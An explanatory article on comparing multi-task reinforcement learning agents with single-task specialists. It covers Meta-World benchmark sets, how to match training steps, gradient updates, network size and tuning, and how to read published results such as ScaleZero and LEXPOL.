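# Evaluating reinforcement learning agents on training tasks and held-out tasks: how to compare them with single-task agents

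## What is compared: agents, tasks and scores

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated workshop. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning are agents that do a single task, such as controlling the plasma in a fusion reactor or steering a balloon in the stratosphere. Multi-task reinforcement learning trains one agent on many tasks together, in the hope that practice on one will help with the others.

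Researchers usually compare an agent trained on several tasks with specialists, agents that were each trained on only one of those tasks. The difference in average score suggests whether training on the tasks together helped or hurt, but the two averages alone are not enough to establish this. Identifying what else is needed requires exact definitions.

### Tasks, episodes and return

An agent practices in episodes. Each episode begins in a starting state, such as a robot arm at rest above a table with a puck on it, and runs for a limited number of steps. At each step the agent observes the state and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent picks actions according to its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems the policy is a neural network.

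A task is an environment with its own reward or success condition. Formally, it is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another (the dynamics), a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) makes the common assumption that all tasks in a set share their states and actions but may differ in their dynamics, starting states and rewards. For example, opening a drawer and pushing a puck are two tasks for the same robot arm.

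The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode, often with later rewards discounted. Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, write the expected return on task $i$ in the usual way:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $H$ is the last step of the episode, $r_i$ is the reward function of task $i$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at each of the first three steps and 0 afterwards gives $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$. The $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, which is needed because starting positions vary and the policy may be random. Evaluators estimate this average by taking the mean over a number of test episodes.

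For a set of $k$ tasks, the standard objective is the plain average:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(\pi)$$

Every task has equal weight in this average, but a task with rewards in the thousands will influence it far more than one with rewards below ten. Even when scores are on a common scale, an agent can reach a high average by excelling on the easy tasks while doing badly on others, as Corrado and colleagues point out.

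Return is measured in whatever units the reward's designer chose, so a reader can't easily tell from a return of 1,500 whether a robot opened a drawer. Robotics benchmarks therefore add a success condition, a yes-or-no test for each episode, and report the success rate, the share of test episodes that pass. Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026), for example, test robot policies on eight kinds of task in *MolmoSpaces*, a collection of more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes. Picking up an object counts as a success if the robot lifts it by at least 1 cm. Opening a drawer or a fridge counts once it is 15% open, which may not be wide enough to take out a dish.

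An agent can earn a high return without reliably succeeding at the task. Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, has had two versions of its reward functions. According to McLean and colleagues, on some tasks maximising the reward under the older version never led to a high success rate.

### Multi-task, single-task and adapting agents

A multi-task agent is one policy trained on several tasks together. It needs to know which task it is facing, so designers usually attach a label to its observations. The most common is a one-hot label, which has one digit per task, set to 1 for the current task and 0 for all others. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that this simple label is enough because the agent always meets the same N tasks. The label has no digit for task N + 1, so an agent with only this kind of label can't be told that it is facing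 a new task until someone changes its input.

Multi-task agents differ in how much of the network their tasks share. A common baseline on Meta-World has a separate output layer for each task. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) go further and give each simulated control task its own encoder, the part of the network that first processes the observation.

The other side of the comparison is a set of single-task agents, one for each task. For 26 games, that means 26 networks and 26 training runs. Their average score is therefore what a user would get on average by keeping all 26 agents and always picking the right one for the game, not the score of any one agent.

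Adapting agents belong to neither side. They practise on a range of tasks so that they can learn a new one quickly, an approach called meta-reinforcement learning. McLean and colleagues test the two classic methods. MAML searches for starting parameters from which a few updates will produce a good policy on the task at hand. RL² feeds the policy its whole history of states, actions and rewards, so that behaviour can improve from one episode to the next. In their tests, the agent gets ten practice episodes on a held-out task, called its adaptation budget, before the scored episodes begin. In a zero-shot test, the agent has no adaptation budget and is scored on the held-out task without any training on it.

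### Two kinds of held-out test, and Meta-World

A held-out task, one the agent never trained on, can be a new variation of a familiar task, such as a puck in a new place or a drawer in an unfamiliar kitchen. It can also be a new kind of task, such as pulling a lever when no training task had one. Papers report both as generalisation, although they place very different demands on the agent.

The formal language does little to distinguish variations of one task from entirely different tasks. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a family of environments by a context, a parameter that fixes which member of the family the agent faces. The evaluator trains the agent on one set of contexts and tests it on another, and the generalisation gap is the training score minus the test score. *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef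 Monitoring* (2026) sets up its tasks in the same way. But a context can be the coordinates of a puck or the identity of an entire game, and a gap of ten points would mean quite different things in the two cases.

Meta-World makes the distinction concrete. It contains 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, among them closing doors, picking up and placing objects, and assembling parts. The Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the official documentation, divide them into sets:

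| Set | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| MT1 | one task | the same task |
| MT10 | 10 tasks | the same 10 tasks |
| MT50 | 50 tasks | the same 50 tasks |
| ML1 | one task, 50 object and goal positions | the same task, 10 held-out positions |
| ML10 | 10 tasks | 5 held-out tasks |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | 5 held-out tasks |

An MT10 score is a score on training tasks, no matter how varied the ten tasks are. ML1 tests agents on new variations of a task, while ML10 and ML45 test them on new kinds of task. The metric for all of them is the mean success rate over the evaluation tasks.

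The designers of ML10 chose training tasks that resemble the held-out tasks in structure. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) lists the held-out tasks as closing a door, opening a drawer, placing a puck on a shelf, sweeping a puck into a hole and pulling a lever. The training tasks include opening a door, closing a drawer, picking and placing a puck, and sweeping a puck off the table. Opening a drawer is held out in ML10 but is a training task in MT10, so "success on drawer-open" means little unless one knows which set the agent trained on.

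Sources differ on whether objects and goals have fixed positions and whether the agent can see the goal, and both affect the difficulty. According to the Farama Foundation's page, objects and goals have fixed positions in MT10 and MT50. McLean and colleagues describe random positions, test each task once at each of 50 goal locations, and write that the current version no longer distinguishes a "fixed" from a "conditioned" benchmark. A specialist that always finds the drawer in the same place has an easier problem than a multi-task agent that finds it in different places. McLean and colleagues hide the goal's coordinates in the meta-learning sets. *METTA* (2026), which tests a new adaptation method, hides them in ML1 but shows them in ML10 and ML45, following the convention of its baselines.

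Other benchmarks define a task differently. In the Atari suite, a collection of old video games with a shared interface, each game is a task. *MolmoSpaces* keeps the same kinds of task but uses new scenes. Kim and colleagues note that the definition of a task varies strongly between papers, and that many count every combination of verb and object as a separate task. Under that definition, opening a drawer and opening a fridge are two tasks, whereas *MolmoSpaces* treats them as one. For an agent trained only on drawers, opening a fridge would therefore be a new task under the first definition and a new variation of a familiar task under the second.

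### The standard comparison

Write $S_i^{\text{multi}}$ for the multi-task agent's score on task $i$, whether return, success rate or something else, and $S_i^{\text{single}}$ for the score of the specialist in that task. The standard comparison is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_i^{\text{multi}} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} S_i^{\text{single}}$$

and the usual reading takes $\Delta$ as the effect of sharing. If $\Delta$ is positive, practice on some tasks helped with others, which researchers call positive transfer. A negative $\Delta$ points to interference, a loss on one task caused by training on others. There is a plausible mechanism for that loss. The tasks pull on the same parameters, and an update that improves one can make another worse. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) adds that the trouble is worst when rewards differ in scale. Some papers build an expectation about the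 sign into the set-up: *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* (2025) treats its single-task agents on MT10 and MT50 as the upper bound on performance.

In a typical comparison, Pu and colleagues trained one agent, ScaleZero, on 26 Atari games and compared it with 26 specialists built on an earlier design, UniZero. Scores are human-normalised, so 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes this metric as standard in the early multi-task work on Atari. ScaleZero's mean score was 0.39 and the specialists' was 0.38. Pu and colleagues conclude that ScaleZero reduces interference and enables positive transfer.

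ScaleZero's mean score was only 0.01 higher than the specialists', which is too small a difference to support a strong conclusion. Its median was lower, at 0.16 against 0.21. ScaleZero also has a different architecture from the specialists, so the comparison mixes the effect of sharing one network across games with the effect of the new architecture. Pu and colleagues trained the old design on all 26 games together, and its mean score was 0.31, against 0.38 for its single-task versions. Sharing therefore appears to have lowered the mean score, and the new architecture appears to have made up the loss.

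On 18 simulated control tasks, the same paper's results are reversed. The specialists have the higher mean, 787.2 to 769.7, and ScaleZero has the higher median, 887.3 to 875.1. This time the paper calls the median particularly informative, as a sign of robust performance on most tasks. But ScaleZero scores lower than the specialists on eleven tasks, higher on five and the same on two. A single task, spinning an object with a finger, accounts for three quarters of the difference in means. One network that comes this close to 18 separate ones is useful, but the two averages alone are a poor guide to which tasks sharing a network helped or hurt.

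Larger gaps can be just as hard to interpret. In *UniDex-ViTac* (2026), a study of robot manipulation with ten objects, the specialists succeed in 94.3% of trials and a single generalist in 68.3%. The specialists used privileged simulator information and human reference data, while the generalist had only the sensor inputs available to a deployed robot and learned offline from the specialists' successful episodes. The paper notes the difference in inputs, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a multi-task reinforcement learning run with the specialists' observation settings ended lower still, at 56.0%. However, that figure comes from a training curve, and the other two come from a final evaluation.

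Measuring a gap between multi-task and single-task agents does not explain what causes it. *Distillation for Efficient Multitask Manipulation Policies via Conditional Flow Matching* (2026), whose robot policies learned from a dataset rather than by reinforcement learning, attributes the shortfall of its plain multi-task policy to limited capacity, since more tasks leave less of the network for each. But other multi-task training methods in the same paper beat the average of the single-task policies, so capacity cannot be the full explanation unless those methods also used much larger networks.

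Reading $\Delta$ as the effect of sharing requires several assumptions. The multi-task agent and the specialists must have had the same practice on each task, the same computation to learn from it, the same pretraining, if any, and equally careful tuning. Their networks must be comparable in size and design. They must have received the same inputs and faced the same version of each task, with the same rewards and range of goal positions. A point must be worth the same on every task, and "success" must be defined the same way and measured at the same moment of the episode. The evaluator must have tested typical training runs and saved copies, with enough test episodes that $\Delta$ is larger than the noise. On held-out tasks, the meaning of $\Delta$ also depends on whether the specialist practised the held-out task, which the multi-task agent did not, or a different task.

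## Match experience and computation on the training tasks

How much training a specialist should get depends on its role in the comparison. Some papers treat specialists as rivals to beat, so the specialists need a fair training budget. Others use them as a reference for scaling the multi-task agent's scores, and then the paper only has to state the budget. A third use is as an upper bound on the multi-task agent's performance. These specialists need a much larger budget, because they must learn the task about as well as any agent could.

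### Why a specialist is not an upper bound

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks* introduces LEXPOL, an agent that uses a short description of the task to blend the actions of several small policies. The paper calls its single-task agents an upper bound, on the grounds that a standard algorithm would reach ideal performance if it had only one task to learn. After 2 million training steps per task, the single-task agents had a success rate of 93% on MT10, compared with 86% for LEXPOL. On MT50, the rates were 72% and 64%. The single-task agents therefore failed in 28% of test episodes on MT50, so another agent could do much better. On MT10, an extended version of LEXPOL reached 90%, three points below the single-task agents. With standard errors of 7.5 and 5.1 points, that gap is too small to show that the single-task agents were better.

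Let $J_i^*$ be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve on task $i$. Neither the multi-task agent nor the specialist can exceed it, but either may score higher than the other. A specialist's return is an upper bound only if its training reached $J_i^*$, and evaluators rarely know whether it did.

Interference is still a good reason to expect specialists to perform better. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* that joint training often performs worse than single-task training, mainly because the tasks' gradients conflict. A task's gradient shows how to change the network's parameters to improve fastest on that task. Suppose a network has two parameters, and one task's gradient is (1, 0) while another's is (−2, 1). Their average is (−0.5, 0.5). A small step along this average helps the second task and harms the first, because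 the second gradient is larger and points partly the opposite way.

Navon and colleagues treat each update as a bargaining problem and choose the direction with the largest product of gains across tasks. In this example the direction is (0.32, 1.38), which improves both tasks. The amount of interference therefore depends partly on how designers combine the gradients, and a shared network that falls short with one method may do better with another.

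Shared training also has advantages, such as better exploration. An agent that has learned to grip a door handle will sometimes pull a drawer open by accident, while a drawer specialist that starts with random movements may never see a reward. *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this idea some theoretical support. It shows that, for tasks with a finite number of states, a multi-task algorithm can have a substantial advantage in exploration over single-task learning and can avoid negative transfer.

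Shared knowledge of the environment is another advantage. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* points out that a robot's body obeys the same physics in every task, so an agent that learns a model of the dynamics needs to learn it only once. If the dynamics take $d_{\text{dyn}}$ steps to learn and each task's reward takes $d_{\text{rew}}$, then $K$ tasks need about $d_{\text{dyn}} + K d_{\text{rew}}$ steps with a shared model, and $K(d_{\text{dyn}} + d_{\text{rew}})$ without one. In a hypothetical example where the dynamics take 900,000 steps and each reward takes 100,000, ten tasks would need 1.9 million steps with a shared model and 10 million without one.

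The paper assumes that model-free agents, which don't learn the dynamics explicitly, get no such saving because interference stops them from sharing what they learn. The results in its own tables suggest that this is too pessimistic. They include scores for BRC, a model-free agent with a very large network. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues trained it both on single tasks and on many together in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025). On nine humanoid tasks, the multi-task version scored higher on six, including 772 against 439 for running. On the other three it trailed by at most 22 points, with both versions above 800. In a harder set of 14 tasks, where the humanoid also has hands, the multi-task version led on 11, but it scored 515 for walking against the single-task version's 771. Sharing a network could therefore make an agent's score on a task much higher or much lower than that of a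 single-task agent.

In an earlier case, *IMPALA* (2018), one agent trained on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world outperformed 30 separately trained experts throughout training and showed positive transfer on language and laser-tag tasks. The multi-task agent also used population-based training, which adjusts settings such as the learning rate during the run, so training on the tasks together may not account for the whole gain.

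Assumed upper bounds on performance can fail, as work on continual learning shows. A continual learner trains on tasks one after another and tends to forget the old ones. Researchers therefore often use a multi-task agent, which can practise every task throughout training, as a "soft upper bound" on its performance. *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) tested a continual learner called 3RL on 20 Meta-World tasks, with 500,000 steps per task. 3RL replays old experience and has a memory of recent steps. It matched its multi-task counterpart and beat continual learners that received a task label, even though it had to infer the task from what happened in the episode. Those labelled learners had also been considered a soft upper bound.

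In that study, training a separate agent for each of ten tasks still gave the best single-task performance. 3RL learned only four of the ten, but it learned those faster than the specialists did, except for the first task, even though it spent most of its computation replaying old tasks. A specialist can therefore perform better at the end of training despite learning more slowly.

### Two million steps or twenty million

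Suppose an evaluator trains one agent on ten tasks for 2 million steps each, 20 million in total. Each specialist could reasonably get 2 million steps or 20 million, and the evaluator could also match computation or time instead of steps:

| What is equal | Each specialist's budget | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | 2 million steps | Given the same practice on a task, does training on nine others help? |
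| Total steps per agent | 20 million steps | If only one task matters, is it worth spending any steps on the others? |
| Gradient updates | a tenth of the multi-task agent's updates, or all of them | Which makes better use of the computation spent on learning? |
| Wall-clock time | as many steps as fit in the time | Which gives better agents by a deadline, on this hardware? |

The natural way to measure the effect of sharing is to give each specialist as many steps on its task as the multi-task agent gets on that task. The ten specialists then use 20 million steps in total, the same as the multi-task agent. This comparison also suits a laboratory that needs all ten skills and can run 20 million steps.

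If the multi-task agent and each of the ten specialists train for 20 million steps, the specialists use 200 million steps in total. The multi-task agent gets only a tenth as many steps on each task as that task's specialist. It would be strong evidence for transfer if the multi-task agent still performed better, but if it performs worse, the reason may be that it trained less on each task.

The two rules can give opposite results. Suppose a drawer specialist succeeds in 60% of episodes after 2 million steps and in 90% after 20 million, while the multi-task agent succeeds in 75%. The multi-task agent leads by 15 points at equal steps per task and trails by 15 at equal total steps. If a paper reports only one of these results without saying which, readers cannot tell whether sharing helped.

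Small budgets can also hide how well specialists can perform. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which separate policies handle the phases of one task and share a single budget. Suppose each of $M$ specialists would beat a shared policy given unlimited data, and each needs at most $B_0$ steps to come close enough to its own limit. The paper proves that a total of $M B_0$ steps, divided evenly, is then enough for every specialist to keep an advantage. If ten specialists need 3 million steps each, the guarantee requires 30 million in total, more than the evaluator's 20 million. The specialists might still win with less, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But if they lost with 2 million steps each, that wouldn't show that they would also lose with 3 million.

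A multi-task agent can have less experience than a single-task agent when steps are counted per task, but more when they are counted in total. In *Learning to Multi-Task by Active Sampling*, Sharma, Hegde and colleagues (2017) trained agents on sets of 6 to 21 Atari games. Their agents practised a game more often when their score was far below a target, the published score of a single-task agent trained on that game for 100 million steps. The multi-task agents had an average of 50 million steps per game, half as many as the single-task agents. In total, however, the agent for six games had 300 million steps, three times as many as any one single-task agent, and the agent for 21 games had more than ten times as many.

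Sharma and colleagues divided the agent's score on each game by the specialist's, capped the ratio at 1 and averaged the results. The best agent for each set scored between 0.60 and 0.96. The shortfall may be due partly to having half the practice and partly to interference. Separating the two would require the specialists' scores at 50 million steps. Because of the cap, an agent that doubles the specialist's score on a game gets no more credit than one that equals it.

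Their comparison between multi-task agents is easier to interpret, because the total practice was the same. Agents that chose the next game at random scored only 0.26 to 0.40, so the way an agent divides its steps among tasks can matter a great deal. It also makes experience harder to match. If an agent spends 5 million of its 20 million steps on opening a drawer, measuring the effect of sharing requires giving a drawer specialist 5 million steps too. Giving the specialist 2 million steps, the average per task, would compare two complete methods, including the choice of what to practise.

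The phrase "the same total environment step budget" can be ambiguous. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* uses it for an experiment in which agents trained on one, four or nine tasks at a time, and the average score on eight shared tasks rose with the number of training tasks. The paper limits training to 1 million environment steps. If that is the total for each agent, the nine-task agent had about 111,000 steps per task and still beat single-task agents that had 1 million, which would be remarkable. The limit more likely applies to each task, because the paper follows the set-up of Nauman and colleagues, who gave their agents 1 million steps per task. In that case, the nine-task agent had 9 million steps in total, and the result shows that training on several tasks together helped when the number of steps per task was equal.

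### Updates and time

Two agents that take the same number of steps can make very different numbers of gradient updates. An agent learns through these updates, each of which adjusts the network using a batch of stored steps, and its designers decide how often to make them. The web-browsing agent in *DOM-Q-NET* (Jia, Kiros and Ba, 2019) makes an update after every step in every task. On that schedule, the ten-task agent would make 20 million updates, as many as ten specialists combined. If it instead took one step in each of the ten tasks in parallel and then made a single update, it would make only 2 million updates from the same 20 million steps, the same number as one specialist.

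Nauman and colleagues use a schedule of this second type, with two updates per round for both kinds of agent. On 20 humanoid tasks, BRC matched the performance of the best single-task agents with 40 times fewer gradient updates. A factor of 20 comes from the schedule, since one update serves 20 tasks, and the remaining factor of two comes from needing half as many steps. The researchers also quadrupled the batch size for multi-task training, so the number of stored steps that the network processed probably fell by a factor closer to 10 than 40. That is still a large reduction, but it shows why update counts should be reported with batch sizes. LEXPOL's batches contain 128 stored steps per task, so one update on MT10 uses 1,280 steps.

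Matching updates, like matching steps, requires deciding whether each specialist gets the multi-task agent's total or all the specialists share it. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one language-model agent on three kinds of computer task and compared it with three specialists whose updates added up to the same total. The shared agent had the higher mean score, which favours training a shared agent when the total number of updates is fixed. Each specialist received only a third of those updates on average, so the result doesn't show that the shared agent would beat a specialist trained with all of them.

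Even with matched data and computation, a shared policy can do much worse than single-task policies. In *ManiLadder*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this with imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy demonstrations instead of seeking reward. They fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on 112 simulated manipulation tasks, with 20 demonstrations per task. The shared policy trained for 112 times as many steps as each single-task policy, so the totals were equal. Its average success rate was 8.6%, against 33.5% for the single-task policies, and it was worse in all 32 groups of tasks.

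The tasks come in four levels of difficulty, and Gao and colleagues also trained one policy for each of the first three levels:

| Level | One policy per task | One policy per level | One policy for all 112 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 75.4% | 57.9% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 24.1% | 8.2% |
| 3 | about 16% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Success fell at every level as more tasks shared a policy. Neither a shortage of demonstrations nor the total number of training steps can explain the drop. The cause could be interference between tasks, a network too small for 112 tasks, or training settings that suit one task better than many.

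The result only partly applies to reinforcement learning. An imitation-trained specialist receives successful examples from the start, so it has no exploration problem that training on other tasks could help with. *ManiLadder* therefore tests the drawbacks of sharing without one of its main benefits. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the same tasks might lose less from sharing, or even gain on tasks where a specialist would never find the reward.

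Wall-clock time matters most when a simulator produces steps quickly. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) describes simulators that have cut single-task experiments from days to minutes by running many copies of an environment at once. These simulators can also change which algorithm looks best. Some methods that reuse stored experience normally learn from relatively few steps, but the paper notes that they become unstable and lose this advantage with so many copies running. An evaluator who counts steps in a slow simulator might therefore choose a different algorithm from one who counts minutes in a fast simulator.

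Time comparisons also depend on the number of machines. Suppose ten specialists take one hour each to train and the multi-task agent takes six. On one machine, the specialists take ten hours in total, so the multi-task agent finishes first. On ten machines, the specialists train in parallel and finish in one hour. Reporting processor hours as well as elapsed time removes this ambiguity. In *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*, for example, the new multi-task agent trained for about 10 hours on two graphics processors, while multi-task BRC, which has a far larger network, took more than 40 hours on one. The new agent's advantage was at least fourfold in elapsed time but only about half that in processor hours.

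### Compare whole learning curves

Any fixed budget gives only one point on a learning curve, the plot of score against training. If two agents' curves cross, the winner depends on where the evaluator stops. On MT10, the extended version of LEXPOL had a lower success rate than LEXPOL after 100,000 steps per task (30% against 39%) but a higher one after 2 million (90% against 86%). The same reversal occurred on MT50. The paper attributes the extended version's slow start to having more networks to train.

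That paper gives the specialists' scores only at 2 million steps, but gives the multi-task agents' scores at 100,000 and 500,000 steps as well. The comparison therefore leaves out early training, when sharing might help most because a specialist may still be searching for its first success while the multi-task agent can draw on what it has learned from other tasks. LEXPOL could have led the specialists at 100,000 steps and fallen behind later, or trailed them throughout, and a user with a small training budget would want to know which.

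A curve also shows how much training each side needed to reach a given score. Jia and colleagues measured the benefit of sharing this way on MiniWoB, a set of small web tasks such as logging in or ticking checkboxes, by counting the frames, or steps, each side needed to solve all the tasks. Their agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. For nine tasks, one multi-task agent needed about 63,000 frames (7,000 per task), while the nine specialists needed 127,000 combined. With two harder tasks added, the saving fell from about a half to a third, with the multi-task agent needing 319,000 frames (29,000 per task) and the specialists 477,000.

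The total count puts the multi-task agent at one disadvantage. It keeps practising all 11 tasks until it has solved the last one, a simulated social-media page, whereas each specialist stops once it has solved its own. Jia and colleagues therefore also counted the frames needed for each task separately. The gains were large for logging in and ticking checkboxes but less obvious on simple tasks such as navigating a menu tree. They also trained an agent on only the two hard tasks. It needed more frames on each than the agent that also practised the nine easier tasks, which is good evidence that practising the easier tasks helped.

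Two agents can't be compared by how many frames they need to solve a task if one of them never solves it. A single-task agent that still scores zero after 20 million steps has no frame count to report, and leaving that task out would hide the multi-task agent's clearest advantage. The evaluator can report the number of unsolved tasks separately and show the learning curves for those tasks up to the end of the training budget.

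If the horizontal axis is labeled only "environment steps", it could mean steps per task or total steps. After 2 million steps on each of ten tasks, the multi-task agent's score belongs at 2 million on a per-task axis and at 20 million on a total-steps axis. Switching from steps per task to total steps therefore stretches its curve tenfold but leaves the single-task agents' curves unchanged.

For the ten-task example, the most informative design is to train every specialist for 20 million steps and plot its whole learning curve. The score at 2 million steps allows a comparison at equal steps per task, and the score at 20 million allows one at equal total steps. If a specialist's curve is flat between those points, the two comparisons give nearly the same result for that task. If the curve is still rising steeply at 2 million, any lead the multi-task agent has there may disappear as the specialist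 trains longer.

This design requires 200 million specialist steps instead of 20 million, and the learning rate schedule can complicate it. Many training runs reduce the learning rate, the size of each update, on a schedule based on the planned length. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, lowered it steadily throughout training. A specialist 2 million steps into a 20-million-step run is then still making large updates, while one planned to stop at 2 million has finished with small ones, so the two may score quite differently. With such a schedule, the evaluator needs separate runs for the two budgets, or a constant learning rate on both sides of the comparison.

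## Match model size, tuning and prior training

Two agents with equal practice and computation can still differ in network size, how carefully their settings were tuned, and what they had learned before the experiment. Any of these differences can change a score as much as training one agent on several tasks does.

### Two ways to match parameters

The usual measure of a network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If a multi-task agent for ten tasks has 50 million parameters, the evaluator can give each single-task agent 50 million too, for a total of 500 million, or give each one 5 million, so that the ten together match the multi-task agent's size.

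Comparing a multi-task agent of 50 million parameters with specialists of the same size tests whether sharing helps, because the agents differ only in the tasks they practise. Each specialist can use its whole network for one task, while the multi-task agent must use its network for all ten. If the multi-task agent still wins, extra capacity can't be the reason. Specialists of 5 million parameters each are a suitable comparison for a user who needs all ten skills and has limited memory, because together they are the same size as the multi-task agent. This comparison favours the multi-task agent wherever 5 million parameters are too few for a task, so a win may be weak evidence of transfer.

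Published comparisons often follow neither rule. Pu and colleagues list the sizes of ScaleZero and of the UniZero specialists they compared it with:

| Tasks | ScaleZero | One specialist | All specialists together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 366.4 million | 43.8 million | 1,139 million |
| 18 control tasks | 339.9 million | 26.1 million | 470 million |
| 4 text games | 250.2 million | 127.5 million | 510 million |

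On Atari, ScaleZero has 366 million parameters, 8.4 times as many as one specialist and a third as many as all 26 specialists combined. Its near tie with the specialists is therefore a good result for someone with limited memory, but it doesn't show how well specialists of ScaleZero's size would have done.

The totals also depend on whether they include the pretrained text encoder. Every agent for the text games includes this 110.1-million-parameter encoder, so the table's total for the four specialists includes it four times. By that count, ScaleZero is half the specialists' combined size. Without the encoder, ScaleZero has 140.1 million parameters, twice the specialists' combined 69.6 million.

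ScaleZero's main network also contains eight "expert" sub-networks, and each piece of input passes through only one of them and a shared one. On Atari, the main network has 254.9 million parameters but uses about 56 million at a time. The older design, trained on all 26 games, has 56.7 million in its main network and uses them all. The two multi-task agents therefore use similar amounts of computation per input in their main networks, but ScaleZero has 4.5 times as many parameters there. Its higher mean score (0.39 against 0.31) could come from routing inputs to different experts, the extra parameters or both.

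Many agents for robot control have an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the return that an action will lead to. The critic guides training and is not used afterwards. In the control agents of Nauman and colleagues, the actor is a small network 256 units wide, while the critic is 4,096 units wide and has roughly 256 million parameters. Comparing actor sizes is useful when memory on the robot is a concern, but critic size matters more for the effect of sharing on learning.

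### Size can pass for architecture

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, asked whether the scores of elaborate multi-task architectures come from their design or from their extra parameters. They rebuilt three such architectures: Soft Modularization, which learns how to route each task through a set of modules; PaCo, which composes each task's parameters from shared components; and MOORE, which combines the outputs of several expert networks. They compared each with a simple baseline, an actor and a critic with three hidden layers each and a separate output for every task. They widened the baseline's layers until it had at most as many parameters as the architecture it was compared with, and trained each agent for 2 million steps per task with ten seeds.

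The plain agent matched or beat all three architectures on MT10 and MT50. In the researchers' own runs, PaCo had a success rate of 73.6% on MT10 and 58.9% on MT50, and MOORE had 83.2% and 72.0%. Widening the plain agent further brought smaller and smaller gains.

To isolate the effect of architecture, McLean and colleagues removed some training tricks that PaCo and Soft Modularization normally use and used the same settings for every method. This may have lowered the specialized architectures' scores. MOORE's original paper reports 88.7% on MT10, about five points more than the rerun, although it used 10 test episodes and the rerun used 50. A small lead over MOORE would therefore prove little. But the plain agent did at least about as well without a special architecture, which is enough to make any comparison between networks of different sizes suspect.

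Most of the benefit of extra width came from the critic. On MT10, the researchers started with an actor and a critic that were each 1,024 units wide, with about 2.1 million weights between their hidden layers. They then shrank one of the two to 400 units (320,000 weights) or 200 units (80,000). Shrinking the actor made little difference, while shrinking the critic lowered the success rate substantially. They suggest that the critic needs the extra capacity because it has to estimate returns for all the tasks.

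McLean and colleagues trained no single-task agents, so their results can't show whether single-task or multi-task agents gain more from size. Nauman and colleagues trained both. On nine humanoid tasks, the single-task agents stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while the multi-task agent was still improving beyond 250 million. These networks had normalisation layers and shortcut connections to keep training stable. Enlarging networks without these features reduced performance in both single-task and multi-task training.

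That last finding seems to conflict with the success of wide plain networks on Meta-World, but the difference in tasks may explain it. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that Meta-World's tasks are short and similar to each other, with rewards that guide the agent throughout. Learning to run as a humanoid is probably a harder test of a critic. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a bigger network is better.

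Size can even change the sign of $\Delta$, the multi-task average minus the specialists' average. Nauman and colleagues tested a multi-task agent with a separate output for each task, and it beat the specialists only above a certain size. An evaluator who tested only one size could therefore have reported either interference or transfer, depending on the size chosen. A version that told tasks apart by a learned vector did better at every size. The tasks' gradients also conflicted less often in larger networks, which could explain the change in sign.

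Large networks don't remove interference everywhere, though. On 26 Atari games, the same paper gives the multi-task agent a mean human-normalised score of 0.849, against 0.667 for the specialists. But the specialists scored higher on 15 of the games, including 960 against 105 on Bank Heist. (The specialists have identical scores on two unrelated games, so one entry is probably a slip, but correcting it would change the count by at most one.)

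Giving each specialist a network as large as the multi-task agent's can handicap the specialist if its network doesn't train well at that size. McLean and colleagues found that their widest networks had the most dormant neurons, which hardly respond to any input, when trained on the ten tasks of MT10, and almost none when trained on fifty tasks. A network of that size trained on a single task might have even more, although the success rate on MT10 still rose with width. It is safer to train both sides at several sizes, say 4, 16, 64 and 256 million parameters, and plot score against size. The plot shows how the two sides compare at equal size and at each side's best size. The second comparison is fairer if the specialists peak at a smaller size.

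### Tuning

Specialists can have a different learning rate for every task, while a multi-task agent usually has one for all of them. Suppose an evaluator tries five learning rates. Training ten specialists for 2 million steps each at each rate takes 100 million steps in total, the same as training a multi-task agent for 20 million steps at each rate. The evaluator can then choose a separate rate for each of the ten tasks with the specialists, but only one rate for the multi-task agent.

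Tuning each agent separately for its task benefits users, but it confounds an estimate of the effect of sharing. The evaluator can report the specialists' average twice, once with the best learning rate for each task and once with the single rate that works best across all ten. Both averages come from the same 50 runs, and the difference between them measures the benefit of separate tuning.

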